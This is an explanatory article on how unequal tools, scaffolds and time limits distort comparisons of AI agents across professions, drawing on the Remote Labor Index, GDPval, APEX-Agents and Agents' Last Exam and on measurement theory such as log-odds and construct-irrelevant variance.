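# How Unequal Tools and Scaffolds Distort Comparisons of AI Agents Across Professions

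## How agents are tested across professions

An AI *agent* is a language model together with the program and tools that let it act over many steps, such as opening a file, running code, looking at the result and trying again. Many early tests of agents covered programming or simple computer chores. Since 2025 several groups have published larger collections of tasks, called *occupation-spanning suites*, that cover the work of lawyers, nurses, mechanical engineers, film editors and dozens of other professions, with a common way of scoring them. People read the total score as a sign of how much paid computer work AI can do, and the breakdown by profession as a sign of where a model is strong or weak. The program and tools around the model complicate both readings, because they also affect the score and suit some professions better than others.

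### One task from brief to grade

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on freelance projects. In one project, a client has an engagement ring with an emerald-cut stone (a rectangle with cropped corners) and wants to see it with a marquise cut (an oval with pointed ends). The client supplies one image file, containing a photo of the ring and a table of specifications, and asks for a new 3D model and photorealistic pictures in rose gold and yellow gold. A paid professional completed the job, and the files they handed over, the *deliverable*, are now the standard for judging an agent's attempt.

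The agent starts from the same brief and image. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes how the center's staff equipped agents for a round of testing in 2026. Each agent is built around a *model*, which takes in text and images and produces text. The model cannot open Blender or save a file on its own, so it runs inside a program called a *scaffold* (many sources say "harness"). The scaffold passes the brief to the model, then carries out each action the model requests and returns the result, until the model signals that it has finished or a limit runs out. Scaffolds also manage *context*, the text that a model can take in at once, usually by summarizing older steps when the record grows too long. The testers used Claude Code for Anthropic's models and Codex CLI for OpenAI's, both products that programmers use every day. They also added a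 second agent as a critic, which opens the finished files, takes screenshots and checks the work against the brief. The first agent then revises the work.

*Tool access* covers the software, files, web access, computing power and data an agent can use during a task. For the ring, this meant a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a powerful graphics processor if the rendering needed one. An agent can operate the desktop through the *command line*, typing commands and code without looking at the screen. For example, it might write a script that builds the ring from coordinates. It can also operate the desktop through *computer use*, in which the scaffold sends the model a screenshot, the model responds with a click or a keystroke, and the cycle repeats. The client's photo is of little use to an agent whose scaffold cannot show it pictures. Agents on this suite may browse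 the web, but Mazeika and colleagues block certain sites where a professional's own deliverable might turn up.

Time and budget limits also varied. In the 2026 round, each project had up to 24 hours and a default budget of $50. The default was $150 for Anthropic's Fable 5 because its higher prices would otherwise have cut more projects short. In the suite's first round, the computer-use scaffold had a default limit of one hour.

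The *grader* comes last. Under the protocol of Mazeika and colleagues, an evaluator compares the agent's files with the professional's in a web viewer and judges, as a reasonable client would, whether the agent's work is worse than the professional's, good enough to accept, or better. Three evaluators judge independently, spending at most about 20 minutes each, and the majority decides. The *automation rate* is the share of projects on which human judges find the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. The verdict on the same ring could change if the evaluator had a fussier client in mind or the viewer displayed the 3D model badly.

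The model is one component among several, and testers do not always hold the others fixed. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) ran OpenAI's models with web search and a code interpreter, but ran Claude through its ordinary web interface to include its file-creation feature. This choice is defensible because it tests something close to what customers get, but it means that the results compare products rather than models alone. The suite Agents' Last Exam (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) makes the task, the agent (scaffold plus model) and the computer environment interchangeable software modules, and a tester can swap the model while keeping the scaffold, or the reverse.

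### Elicitation, competence and breadth

*Elicitation* means trying to get a model to perform as well as it can by adjusting its prompts, tools, scaffold, time and budget. One example is raising the time limit on the ring project from one hour to 24.

The *elicitation gap* is the difference between a model's measured score and the score it would reach with a setup suited to the work. Suppose a model satisfies one jewelry client in ten when it can only write scripts, but would satisfy three in ten with a modeling program it can operate well. Its elicitation gap on jewelry is then 20 percentage points. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) suspected such a gap in the first tests on the Remote Labor Index, because the tests had a one-hour limit and provided little relevant software.

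Nobody observes the second number in this definition, because somebody can always try a better program, a longer prompt or a bigger budget. In practice, evaluators compare a score with the best score from any setup tried so far, which gives a lower estimate of the gap.

A *competence gap* is a difference in a model's performance between two professions that remains when the model is suitably equipped for both. For example, a model has a competence gap if it satisfies twice as many bookkeeping clients as jewelry clients, even with good accounting software for bookkeeping and good modeling software for jewelry. The size of the gap depends on the tasks chosen, so a test with easy bookkeeping tasks and hard jewelry tasks will show a large one.

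*Breadth* is the number of professions, or the share of work, that an agent can do to a stated standard. If the standard is matching professionals on at least half of an occupation's tasks, an agent that meets it in 30 out of 44 occupations has a breadth of 30 occupations. Its breadth would probably be much smaller if the standard were nine tasks in ten.

Much of the interest in breadth is economic. Mazeika and colleagues contrast AI with the electronic calculator, which replaced human calculators but could not do the jobs they moved to next. An AI that could do all of today's remote work, and had not merely been fitted to the test, would probably have general skills that carry over to jobs that do not exist yet. Breadth is also a loose indicator of risk. A long project, including a harmful one, usually takes several kinds of work, and an agent that can do most of them needs people at fewer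 points, so people have fewer chances to notice and object. The indicator is loose because a single narrow skill can be dangerous, and because breadth does not show what an agent is inclined to do. An evaluator who underrates an agent's breadth because its tools were poor will also underrate this risk.

### Four suites

Most of the evidence on agents across professions comes from four suites: the Remote Labor Index, GDPval, Agents' Last Exam and APEX-Agents. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes the last of these, which comes from Mercor, a company that runs a marketplace for expert labor.

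| Suite | Builder | Described by | Source of the tasks | Size | Time for a person | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | OpenAI | Patwardhan and colleagues | Professionals write tasks based on their own work | 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations; 220 public | Mean 8.6 hours, median 4 | Experts compare the agent's work with a professional's, blind |
| Remote Labor Index | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | Mazeika and colleagues | Mostly finished projects from freelancers | 240 projects in 23 categories; 10 public | Mean 28.9 hours, median 11.5 | Three evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's |
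| APEX-Agents | Mercor | Vidgen and colleagues | Professionals act out client projects, then write tasks from the files | 480 tasks in banking, consulting and law; all public | Mean 1.8 hours (experts' estimate) | An AI judge checks a rubric that experts wrote |
| Agents' Last Exam | Group led by the University of California, Berkeley | Sun and colleagues | Experts contribute projects they have completed | 1,490 task instances in 55 subfields; 150 public | Hours to weeks | Mostly scripts that check the output against a reference |

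The test suites define professions differently. For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and selected from them the occupations with the largest total pay among those whose work is mostly digital. An occupation qualified as mostly digital if at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by importance, frequency and relevance, were digital. The task lists came from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's occupational database, and a language model classified the tasks. The full list of occupations, in OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), includes concierges, pharmacists and private detectives as well as lawyers and software developers.

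Mazeika and colleagues rejected O\*NET because even its most detailed activities include entries like "Read materials to determine needed actions", and covering those shows little about coverage of actual jobs. They used the categories of the freelance platform Upwork instead, and ended up with a suite heavy in video, 3D modeling, graphic design and audio. Sun and colleagues started from the federal classification but grouped occupations that use similar software. When they mapped other suites onto their own 55 subfields with help from a language model, GDPval's 44 occupations fell into 16 of them and the Remote Labor Index into 14. The number of professions a suite covers therefore depends a good deal on how professions are classified.

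The number of tasks per profession also matters. APEX-Agents has 160 for each of its three jobs. The public part of GDPval has five per occupation, compared with at least 30 in the full set. Agents' Last Exam has a public subset of 55 tasks meant to cover every subfield, which leaves one task for each. One task per subfield is enough to show that an agent has been tried on a wide range of work, but it is very weak evidence that the agent is worse at one subfield than at a neighboring one.

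Where tasks come from affects how closely they resemble a job. For the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues recruited 358 experienced freelancers, collected 550 past projects and discarded more than half in review. The freelancers received an average of $41 for each old work sample. GDPval's task writers average 14 years of experience, and each task went through about five human reviews. In one task, as Brand and Burnham summarize it, the agent acts as an account manager at a medical equipment maker and must prepare a quote from a price sheet while meeting health standards that it has to look up.

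Vidgen and colleagues put bankers, consultants and lawyers into teams with assigned roles, including one person playing the customer, and had each team carry out an invented project over five to ten days. Each of the 33 projects produced a "world" of emails, spreadsheets and slides, averaging 166 files, and the professionals then wrote tasks that an agent can answer only from those files. In one task, the agent must decide whether the data exposed in a breach counts as personal data under European law, and the same file system also contains an unrelated client's papers. The professionals tried their draft tasks on leading models and revised them to be harder. Brand and Burnham think it is unclear how much this made the tasks less like ordinary work. Their concern seems right, because tasks kept because models fail them are a biased sample of what an analyst does in a week.

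In GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index, the agent gets one prompt, makes one submission and cannot ask the client questions. All four suites leave out physical work.

The times in the table need careful interpretation. Patwardhan and colleagues give the average GDPval task time as 7 hours in their main text, but their appendix gives a mean of 8.6 hours for the full set and 9.5 for the public tasks. The medians, 4 and 5 hours respectively, are a better guide because a few very long tasks (the longest took 605 hours) pull the means up. The times for GDPval and the Remote Labor Index come from professionals' own reports. Vidgen and colleagues checked their estimates by having new experts do 96 of the tasks from scratch. The experts took 1.37 hours per task, compared with an estimate of 1.70.

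Grading differs most. In GDPval, an expert who works in the relevant occupation ranks unlabeled deliverables, and one comparison takes over an hour on average. In APEX-Agents, most answers are short messages. The rubric splits the correct answer into about four statements, and a language model checks whether each is true of the agent's answer. On the suite's main measure, the agent passes only if every statement is true, so an answer that gets three out of four right counts the same as an empty one.

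Sun and colleagues tried to avoid using models as judges where they could, and rejected tasks that could only be tested by asking a model whether the result looked right. Many of their scoring scripts work in two stages. For a machining task, the script might first check whether the cutting tool collides with anything. If it does, the score is zero; otherwise, the script measures how far the finished surface deviates from the reference. Some outputs, such as video clips and rendered scenes, still need a model as judge. The model answers narrow yes-or-no questions, and a program adds up the answers.

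A score of 40% on one suite is therefore not directly comparable to 40% on another. Comparing two professions within one suite can also mislead, even though the builders are the same and the grading style usually is too. A contract review may need little more than a word processor, while the ring task needs a modeling program that the agent can actually operate. If an agent scores high in one profession and low in another, the difference may come partly from the tools rather than the model.

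## When unequal tools distort a comparison

### Splitting the difference between two scores

How much of a difference comes from the tools is a matter of subtraction. Write $S$ for a model's measured score in a profession, $C$ for the score it would reach there with a suitable setup, and $E = C - S$ for its elicitation gap. Then $S = C - E$, and for two professions $a$ and $b$

$$S_a - S_b = (C_a - C_b) - (E_a - E_b).$$

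The left side is the difference shown in a table of results. On the right, $C_a - C_b$ is the competence gap, and $E_a - E_b$, the difference between the two elicitation gaps, is the error that the tools introduce. If poor tools lower a model's scores by 20 points in both accounting and architecture, both scores are too low, but the difference between them is correct.

In an invented example, a model scores 60 in accounting and 20 in architecture. The testers gave it a good spreadsheet program, which covers most of the accounting tasks, but no tool for drawing buildings. With suitable tools for both, it would score 62 and 45. Its elicitation gaps are therefore 2 and 25 points, so 23 points of the measured 40-point difference come from tools and 17 from competence. The measured scores make the model look three times as good at accounting as at architecture, but with suitable tools the ratio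 would be less than 1.4 to 1.

Unequal tools can even reverse a ranking. If the same model had lost 25 points in accounting and 2 in architecture, it would have scored 37 and 43, and architecture would have looked like its stronger field.

So poor equipment alone is no reason to distrust a comparison between professions. A critic has to show that one profession had worse equipment than the other. (Poor equipment is still a reason to distrust a count of how many professions an agent can do, because an equal loss everywhere can push many of them below the standard.)

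Elicitation gaps also vary between models. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, compared more and less demanding ways of testing the same ability. To test grammar, for example, a researcher can ask a model which of two sentences is better English, or can compare the probabilities the model assigns to them, which is less demanding. The more demanding methods produced lower scores, and the drop was largest for models with fewer parameters and less training data. Hu and Frank did not test agents, but Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) did in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. They ran three models of similar strength in three scaffolds on 100 software repair tasks. Moving from the most basic scaffold to the fullest one raised GLM-5.1's score by 13 points and the scores of GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 by 8.5 points each.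 With two runs per combination, chance could easily explain the 4.5-point difference, so the experiment is stronger evidence that scaffolds affect scores than that they affect some models more than others. Still, an evaluator who has estimated the elicitation gap for one model should not assume that another model has the same gap.

### Equal handicaps, unequal losses

The subtraction works only if a point is worth the same everywhere on the scale, which is probably not true. A missing tool cannot lower a score by 23 points in a profession where the model would have scored only 10 with the tool.

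Statisticians often handle this with *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 50% chance is 0 in log-odds, and a 10% chance is about −2.2. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, use this scale to predict which programming tasks an agent will solve. They borrow from item response theory, a method for analyzing exams that gives each test-taker an ability and each question a difficulty. In their version, the probability that model $m$ in scaffold $s$ solves task $j$ is

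$$P = \sigma(\theta_m + \theta_s - \beta_j),$$

where $\theta_m$ is the model's ability, $\theta_s$ the scaffold's, $\beta_j$ the task's difficulty, and $\sigma$ the function that turns log-odds back into a probability. A worse scaffold lowers the log-odds by the same amount on every task, but the loss in percentage points depends on the starting point:

| Score with suitable tools | Score after a loss of one unit in log-odds | Points lost |
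|---|---|---|
| 90% | 77% | 13 |
| 50% | 27% | 23 |
| 10% | 4% | 6 |
| 2% | 0.7% | 1 |

One unit is a large but not unrealistic handicap, since GLM-5.1 gained 13 points, or about half a unit, in the experiment by Zhang, Xu and colleagues.

If two professions start at 50% and 10%, the same log-odds handicap in both shrinks the difference between them from 40 points to 23. If they start at 90% and 50%, it widens the difference from 40 points to 50. The decomposition still holds, since the elicitation gaps in points are unequal in both cases. But an evaluator who calls two professions "equally handicapped" has to say whether that means equal in points or in log-odds.

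Psychologists have known about this problem for decades. In *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) revive a 1978 argument by Geoff Loftus and illustrate it with a 100 km drive. Speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves about 14, so the two changes are equal in speed but not in time. In *Discourse on measurement*, Pedersen, Kellen and colleagues (2025) make the same point about memory. If recall drops by 30 percentage points in people who studied a list lightly and by 16 in people who studied it well, recall rates fell faster in the first group, but their memories did not necessarily fade faster, because nobody knows how memory strength translates into recall.

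The same caution applies to agents. Removing the specialist software might lower scores by 23 points in accounting and 6 in architecture, but that does not establish that accounting depends more on its software. A reversal in the professions' ranking is much firmer evidence. As Wagenmakers and colleagues explain, stretching or squeezing the scale cannot remove an interaction in which the lines cross. If a model does better at accounting with one setup and better at architecture with another, the setups must favor different professions, whatever the scale.

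The log-odds formula also has limits. It applies to single tasks, while a profession's score is an average over many. Suppose a model scores 50% because it has a 95% chance of success on half of the tasks and a 5% chance on the rest. Lowering its log-odds by one unit on every task would reduce its score to about 45%, whereas applying the formula to the average would give 27%. The formula also gives each scaffold one ability for all tasks. That may be reasonable for the four programming benchmarks that Ge and colleagues studied, but a scaffold that suits programmers and hampers film editors needs a different value for each profession, and those are the values in dispute.

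When scores are near zero, they can hide large differences in an agent's competence across categories of work. When Brand and Burnham reviewed the Remote Labor Index in February 2026, the top score was 4%, and the suite has only about ten projects per category. An agent with a 4% chance of completing each project would fail all ten about two times in three. If it were twice as good in one category, it would still fail all ten there more than 40% of the time.

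A score of zero can also have several causes. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) asked agents to collect trade records from an unreliable data service, clean them and submit them. When the models had to do every step themselves, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B both scored zero. That score does not distinguish models that make bad decisions when the service fails from models that cannot write out a long list of records.

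### Three meanings of equal conditions

The obvious remedy is to test every profession under equal conditions, which can mean identical tools everywhere, tools adequate to each profession, or the tools that its human professionals use. Whether an architect without computer-aided design (CAD) software and a lawyer without a database of court decisions are being tested under equal conditions depends on which of these standards is applied.

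Under *identical tools*, both agents might get a word processor, a spreadsheet program and a programming language. Neither has its specialist tool, so the conditions look fair. The lawyer agent can still review a contract, because the contract and the client's instructions contain everything it needs. If the client asks how courts have interpreted a clause, however, it has to rely on the model's memory and cannot check that a case exists. The architect agent can write code that generates a drawing, but it has to work out the position of every wall and door itself. Which loses more depends on the mix of tasks. APEX-Agents gives bankers, consultants and lawyers the same 79 tools, and its task about a data breach comes with articles on the relevant privacy law, as Brand and Burnham describe. A lawyer agent without a legal database loses little on such a task, but it would lose far more on a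 suite full of legal research.

When every profession gets identical tools, nobody has to judge what each one needs, so testers have fewer chances to favor one. Identical tools are also the right choice for a company that plans to give the same agent to every department. But using them does nothing to equalize the elicitation gaps across professions.

Giving agents the professionals' tools may not make a comparison fair, because software designed for people may not suit an agent. Under this approach, a lawyer agent would get a case database, and an architect agent would get a CAD program such as AutoCAD, Revit or MicroStation, all of which O\*NET's *Technology Skills* pages list for architects. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) recorded 48 human workers and four agent setups doing the same 16 tasks, including data analysis, writing and design. The people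 mostly worked visually in graphical programs, while the agents wrote code for nearly everything, even design, although all four setups could click and type on a screen. The underlying models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may use the mouse more. If the pattern persists, a case database that takes a text query and returns text would help the lawyer agent much more than a drawing program built around a mouse would help the architect agent. Architecture would then still have the larger elicitation gap, even though both agents had the same tools as their human colleagues.

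*Adequate tools* are whatever the tasks require, in a form the agent can operate. For the lawyer, this is probably the same database. For the architect, it might be a CAD program that takes written commands and returns images of the result, even if no human architect would want to work that way. Only this standard is directly meant to keep elicitation gaps small in both professions, so $C$ requires it.

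Someone has to decide what is adequate, and adding more tools does not always help. *AlphaDiana* (2026) describes an experiment that removed the tool descriptions and related instructions from two scaffolds and tested two models on science and mathematics questions. Average accuracy fell in three of the four combinations of model and test in ZeroClaw, but rose in three of the four in OpenCode. The removal changed both the prompt and the available tools, so either change could be responsible. Still, a simpler setup suits at least some agents better. The sensible approach is to try several setups in each profession, with similar effort, and compare the best results.

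A scaffold can also distort a comparison by doing too much for the model. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues report that in the original version of the trade-records test, the scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the results. Kimi and Claude both averaged 97.5 points out of 100, and a simple script with no language model got 96.8. The scoring was also faulty, because it checked the form of a submission rather than its contents. Differences between the models appeared only after the researchers had repaired both the scaffold and the scoring. They propose that a score supports a claim about a model only if the model makes the decisions the test is meant to measure. If it doesn't, they say, testers should either give those decisions back to the model or describe the score as the whole system's.

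This rule limits how much software can do and still count as an "adequate" tool. A CAD program that draws a wall where the model specifies is a tool. If a plug-in turns the client's brief into a finished floor plan, it does most of the architect's work, and we would learn little about the model from a high score.

### Whether coping with poor tools is part of competence

A skeptic could reject the whole correction because professionals often have to work with poor tools, and coping well with them is part of being good at a job. On this view, an agent that fails without CAD software is a worse architect than one that finds a workaround. The 20 points in the invented example would then be the model's architecture score, and adding 25 points for better software would excuse poor performance.

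Professionals cope with poor tools, and agents differ in how well they do so. Given poor drawing tools, one agent might write its own script to draw a house, while another hands over a written description. Wang and colleagues saw agents that could not read a client's file look for a different file instead. A client would be right to fault them for that, even if the file format was awkward.

Whether coping with poor tools counts as competence depends on the job. *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) is the classic treatment of this problem in human tests. It discusses *construct-irrelevant variance*, which is variation in scores caused by something other than the ability a test is supposed to measure (the "construct"). For example, if a history exam uses needlessly difficult English, poor readers will get low marks even when they know the history. Messick calls this construct-irrelevant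 difficulty. But if the marks are meant to predict success in work that takes both reading and history, reading skill is relevant, and the poor reader's low mark is a fair prediction.

A test of an AI agent can reasonably include a difficulty if it is part of the job being tested. An architect may well have to deal with an outdated CAD program or a drawing that another firm exported badly, so a test of architectural work can include both. But hardly any client requires an architect to work without CAD software, so the test shouldn't require it either. Likewise, a test of legal work can include answering a judge's question from memory, which a lawyer may have to do, but it shouldn't require a long research memo written without access to case law, which is not a normal part of legal practice.

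Millière and Rathkopf (2026) use a similar test in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*. They define competence as the capacity to meet a standard under fair testing conditions, and they set aside a demand as "auxiliary" if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the capacity being tested. Working without CAD software lowers performance and is independent of architectural skill, since someone can know how to design a safe and pleasant house without knowing how to compute a drawing file by hand.

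Even if coping with missing tools always counts, the argument fails because the comparison is unfair. In the invented example, the architecture tasks tested the model's ability to work around missing software, while the accounting tasks did not because nothing important was missing. So the 40-point difference is between accounting with good tools and architecture plus improvisation. Messick describes a parallel problem between groups of people, where analysts checking exam questions for bias mainly look for irrelevant difficulty that is unequal between the groups. A tester who cares about improvisation should remove important tools in both professions and report the result separately.

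Some cases are hard to classify. Messick concedes that deciding what is irrelevant is "tricky and contentious", and notes that skill in communicating mathematics may be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but part of a broader notion of mathematical ability. Similarly, using a mouse to rotate a 3D model seems irrelevant if "architecture" means design judgment, but relevant if it means doing the job on an ordinary office computer. Seeing that a staircase runs into a beam is relevant under either definition. If an AI model misses the collision even when given clear pictures from every side, that is a weakness in competence, and the evaluator should leave it in $C$.

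### What a model could do and what a product does today

The skeptic's argument is stronger when the question is about a product. An architecture firm considering the agent in the example, with its existing tools, should expect a score of about 20 rather than 45. The missing CAD software is a defect of the product, so the firm has no reason to raise the score to make up for it.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues discuss a version of this objection, that separating model from scaffold is artificial because customers always use the two together. They accept it as a description of deployment but reject it for comparisons of models, where the model's contribution is the question. They add that people read the same score as a property of the model, as a sign of progress on a benchmark, or as a property of the agent, and that only the last reading is well defined without further work. This seems right,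 and it applies to professions too. If an agent with a given scaffold and set of tools completes 20% of a set of architecture tasks, that result can be reported without correction, but it needs correction before it can support the claim that the model is bad at architecture.

The definition of equal conditions should depend on what the comparison is meant to measure. Measuring what a model could do requires adequate tools in every profession, including tools that no product offers yet. If the aim is to measure what a product does, the agent needs the tools that the product's customers have, even if they are much better in one profession than in another. Customers' tools may still differ from those used in the test. An architecture firm might connect the agent to its own CAD software and get better results than the published score, while a law firm might block web access for confidentiality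 and get worse ones.

Another approach leaves tools out. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) regroups existing benchmark results by the mental abilities that the questions require, and uses these profiles to estimate how well AI suits different kinds of work. The profiles describe base models alone. They may help explain why a model struggles with architecture, but they cannot replace the scores of 20 and 45 in the example, which both measure a model working with tools.

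The 25 points between those two numbers also matter for forecasting. If the model could already do 45% of the tasks with software that would take a few months to write, the product's score might more than double without any improvement in the model. In accounting, where the elicitation gap is only 2 points, a large rise would have to come from a better model.

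## Professional software the agent lacks or does not use

An agent can fail an architecture project because its computer has no suitable drawing program, or because it never opens the program it has. The two failures look the same in a table of results. Better software might fix only the first, so anyone estimating an elicitation gap has to find out which one occurred.

### The Remote Labor Index in 2025

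The Remote Labor Index has the best-documented case of missing software. In the first round of tests, in October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues equipped agents in three ways. ChatGPT agent and Manus are finished products with their own tools, so they got little more than the brief and the client's files. Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on a Linux desktop, where a scaffold from Scale AI let it take screenshots, use the mouse and keyboard, edit files and type commands. Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro ran in OpenHands, a command-line scaffold. Google also had a computer-use version of Gemini, but it struggled with the Linux desktop because it had been tuned for web browsers.

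GPT-5 was the only model tested with both a command line and computer use. It automated four of 240 projects (1.7%) by command line and two (0.8%) by computer use, which Mazeika and colleagues take as a sign that models could not yet make full use of a desktop. The evidence is thin. Even if the six successes came from six different projects, and each was equally likely under either setup, a split at least this uneven would occur about 69% of the time. Evaluators also compared agents' deliverables with each other, including those from failed projects. The resulting ratings were 437 for the command line and 432 for computer use, which means the command-line version would win about 51% of comparisons.

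The command-line version could also call separate AI models to generate images, speech and video, and its instructions urged it to do so. According to the paper, the desktop version had no such generators, although the suite's leaderboard page, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, lists them as available to all agents. If the paper is right, the two versions differed in their media generators as well as their interface, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the interface.

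Time was probably a tighter limit than money. The one-hour limit on desktop sessions is short for a project that involves rendering an animation. Scale Labs gives a spending cap of $30 per project, but the average attempt cost $2.34.

The software suited some projects much better than others. Brand and Burnham point out that Photoshop and the computer-aided design program Fusion 360 do not run on Linux, so agents on the desktop had to use GIMP and FreeCAD, which are less capable. Agents at the command line relied on media generators, whose flaws showed up in the agents' work. The video generator, Veo 3, had trouble rendering text, so an agent could write a good script for an advertisement but deliver a video with garbled captions.

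One failure that Mazeika and colleagues mention is a video that ran for eight seconds instead of eight minutes. Veo 3 made clips of about eight seconds, so the agent probably handed over a single clip. A better video generator would have helped, but so would more persistence, since free command-line software can join sixty clips into one film.

The agents' few successes were mostly in audio editing, logos and advertisements, written reports, and interactive charts. An image generator can produce a logo and a few lines of code can produce a chart, but the agents had no equally convenient tool for turning a client's sketches into an accurate building design. Mazeika and colleagues offer another explanation for the failures in architecture and game development: models were bad at checking visual and interactive work. Poor tools and poor visual checking would lead to much the same pattern of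 results, so the 2025 scores don't show how much each contributed.

### A sixfold rise with two possible causes

By July 2026 the testers had moved to the much more generous setup from the ring example, which had a 24-hour limit, more software and a critic agent. The best automation rate rose from 2.5% to about 16%. The Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs report 15.8%, while Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* report 16.1%, a difference of less than one project.

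| Model or product | Setup | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Command line, 2025 | 1.7% | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Linux desktop, 2025 | 2.1% | 5 |
| Manus | Its own product, 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Testers' scaffold after a first upgrade | 3.8% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex CLI, 2026 setup | 6.3% | 15 |
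| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code, 2026 setup | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Code, 2026 setup | 15.8% | 38 |

Better tools cannot explain the whole rise. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 ran in the same scaffold with the same programs, but Fable 5 succeeded on 18 more projects. Fable 5's larger budget mainly offset its higher prices, so most of the 7.5-point difference probably comes from the model.

Crediting everything to better models would be just as rash. The rate doubled between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, but the setup changed along with the model. The Center for AI Safety reports that the critic improves results in practice, but it doesn't give scores with and without the critic. The obvious check is to run an old model in the new setup, but neither the center nor Scale Labs lists such a run.

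The Opus 4.5 result is partial evidence of how much the missing software matters. The testers told Brand and Burnham that before running Opus 4.5, they had installed more software and considerably extended the time limit. It completed nine projects, compared with five for Sonnet 4.5 in the original setup, so the extra software, extra time and newer model together added only four successes. When success rates are this low, though, a few more successes can reflect a sizable improvement. The increase is about 0.6 in log-odds, slightly more than GLM-5.1 gained from a fuller scaffold in the software repair experiment. With counts this small, it could also be due to chance.

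Even a rerun might not give a single answer for how much of the rise came from the tools and how much from the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best agent of 2025 would score 4% in the new setup and that Fable 5 would score 7% in the old one. If we upgrade the tools first, they add 1.5 points and the model then adds 11.8, but if we upgrade the model first, it adds 4.5 points and the tools then add 8.8. Both calculations are correct, and they differ because a strong model gets more out of a good modeling program than a weak model does. That extra gain comes from combining the two. Testers need all four scores to describe the rise properly, and only two of them exist.

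To compare professions, we would also need to know which kinds of project the new setup helped, but the Center for AI Safety gives only one rate per model. The new software probably helped some fields much more than others. Blender takes Python scripts and OpenSCAD builds solid objects from written code, so an agent doing 3D work can do much of it without a mouse. A video editor normally drags clips along a timeline in a program like Kdenlive, and an agent has to either do the same through screenshots or assemble the film with typed commands. All the programs the Center names are free, so agents still work with GIMP and FreeCAD instead of Photoshop and Fusion 360.

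For some jobs, installing more programs may not be enough. The Center for AI Safety names playtesting a real-time game and transcribing music as work that a skilled person does quickly but current agents cannot do. An agent that sees only screenshots misses what happens in the game between them, while a human tester does not, so that part of the failure is probably due to the tools. It is harder to tell whether the tools or the model are at fault in music transcription. A model that takes in only text and images cannot hear the recording and depends on software to turn sound into notes. The agent should have good software of that kind if it exists, but if it doesn't, the limitation is the model's own, because listening is part of the job.

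### Nearly identical tools for three professions

APEX-Agents provides nearly the same tools for all three jobs. Brand and Burnham count 79 tools, while Vidgen and colleagues count 63 in every world, spread over nine applications such as mail, spreadsheets, PDFs and code execution. Two of the ten banking worlds have another 187 tools for looking up company filings and market data. The legal tasks have no equivalent database, but they hardly need one.

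An agent starts with only a to-do list and a few tools for finding, inspecting and adding other tools, so it must add a spreadsheet reader to its "toolbelt" before it can read a spreadsheet. This saves room in the model's context but requires extra tool calls. The figures Vidgen and colleagues report imply that agents made about 1.27 million tool calls across all runs, and that roughly 278,000 of these (22%) only added or inspected tools.

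Brand and Burnham suspect that this setup lowers models' scores. Many of the tools are *wrappers*, which put new commands on top of well-known Python libraries such as python-docx (for editing Word documents). Models have probably seen a lot of code that uses python-docx, but they have to learn the wrapper's commands during the task. Brand and Burnham expect models to score higher with a coding scaffold such as Claude Code, but they did not test this.

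The paper's own data only weakly support these claims. Vidgen and colleagues compared successful and failed runs by the same agent on the same task. The successful runs made about six fewer tool calls and were 3 percentage points more likely to use code at least once. That fits the idea that writing code is the better route, but an agent that is struggling will also make more calls. Agents could write Python in this setup too, and code execution was the tool they used most. The extra steps seldom stopped the commercial models from finishing, since at most 3.2% of any such model's runs hit the 250-step limit.

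MBABench 2.0 provides a more direct comparison. In its 101 tasks, agents build financial models in spreadsheets. Snorkel AI, a data company that helps fund several test suites, published the results on its page *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*. OpenAI's Astra model passed 16 tasks (15.8%) in Codex, a coding scaffold, and eight (7.9%) in ChatGPT. The two products differ in many ways, so the scaffold may not be the reason for the gap. Still, a coding scaffold did better on work that people usually do in Excel, which makes Brand and Burnham's expectation more plausible.

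The results by job show how much can vary even when the tools hardly do. These are the shares of tasks that the six commercial models passed in the tests by Vidgen and colleagues:

| Model | Banking | Consulting | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26.7% | 19.3% | 25.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.3% | 22.7% | 18.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.6% | 13.2% | 20.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.8% | 12.4% | 23.9% |
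| GPT-5 | 27.3% | 12.3% | 15.3% |
| Grok 4 | 17.0% | 12.0% | 16.5% |

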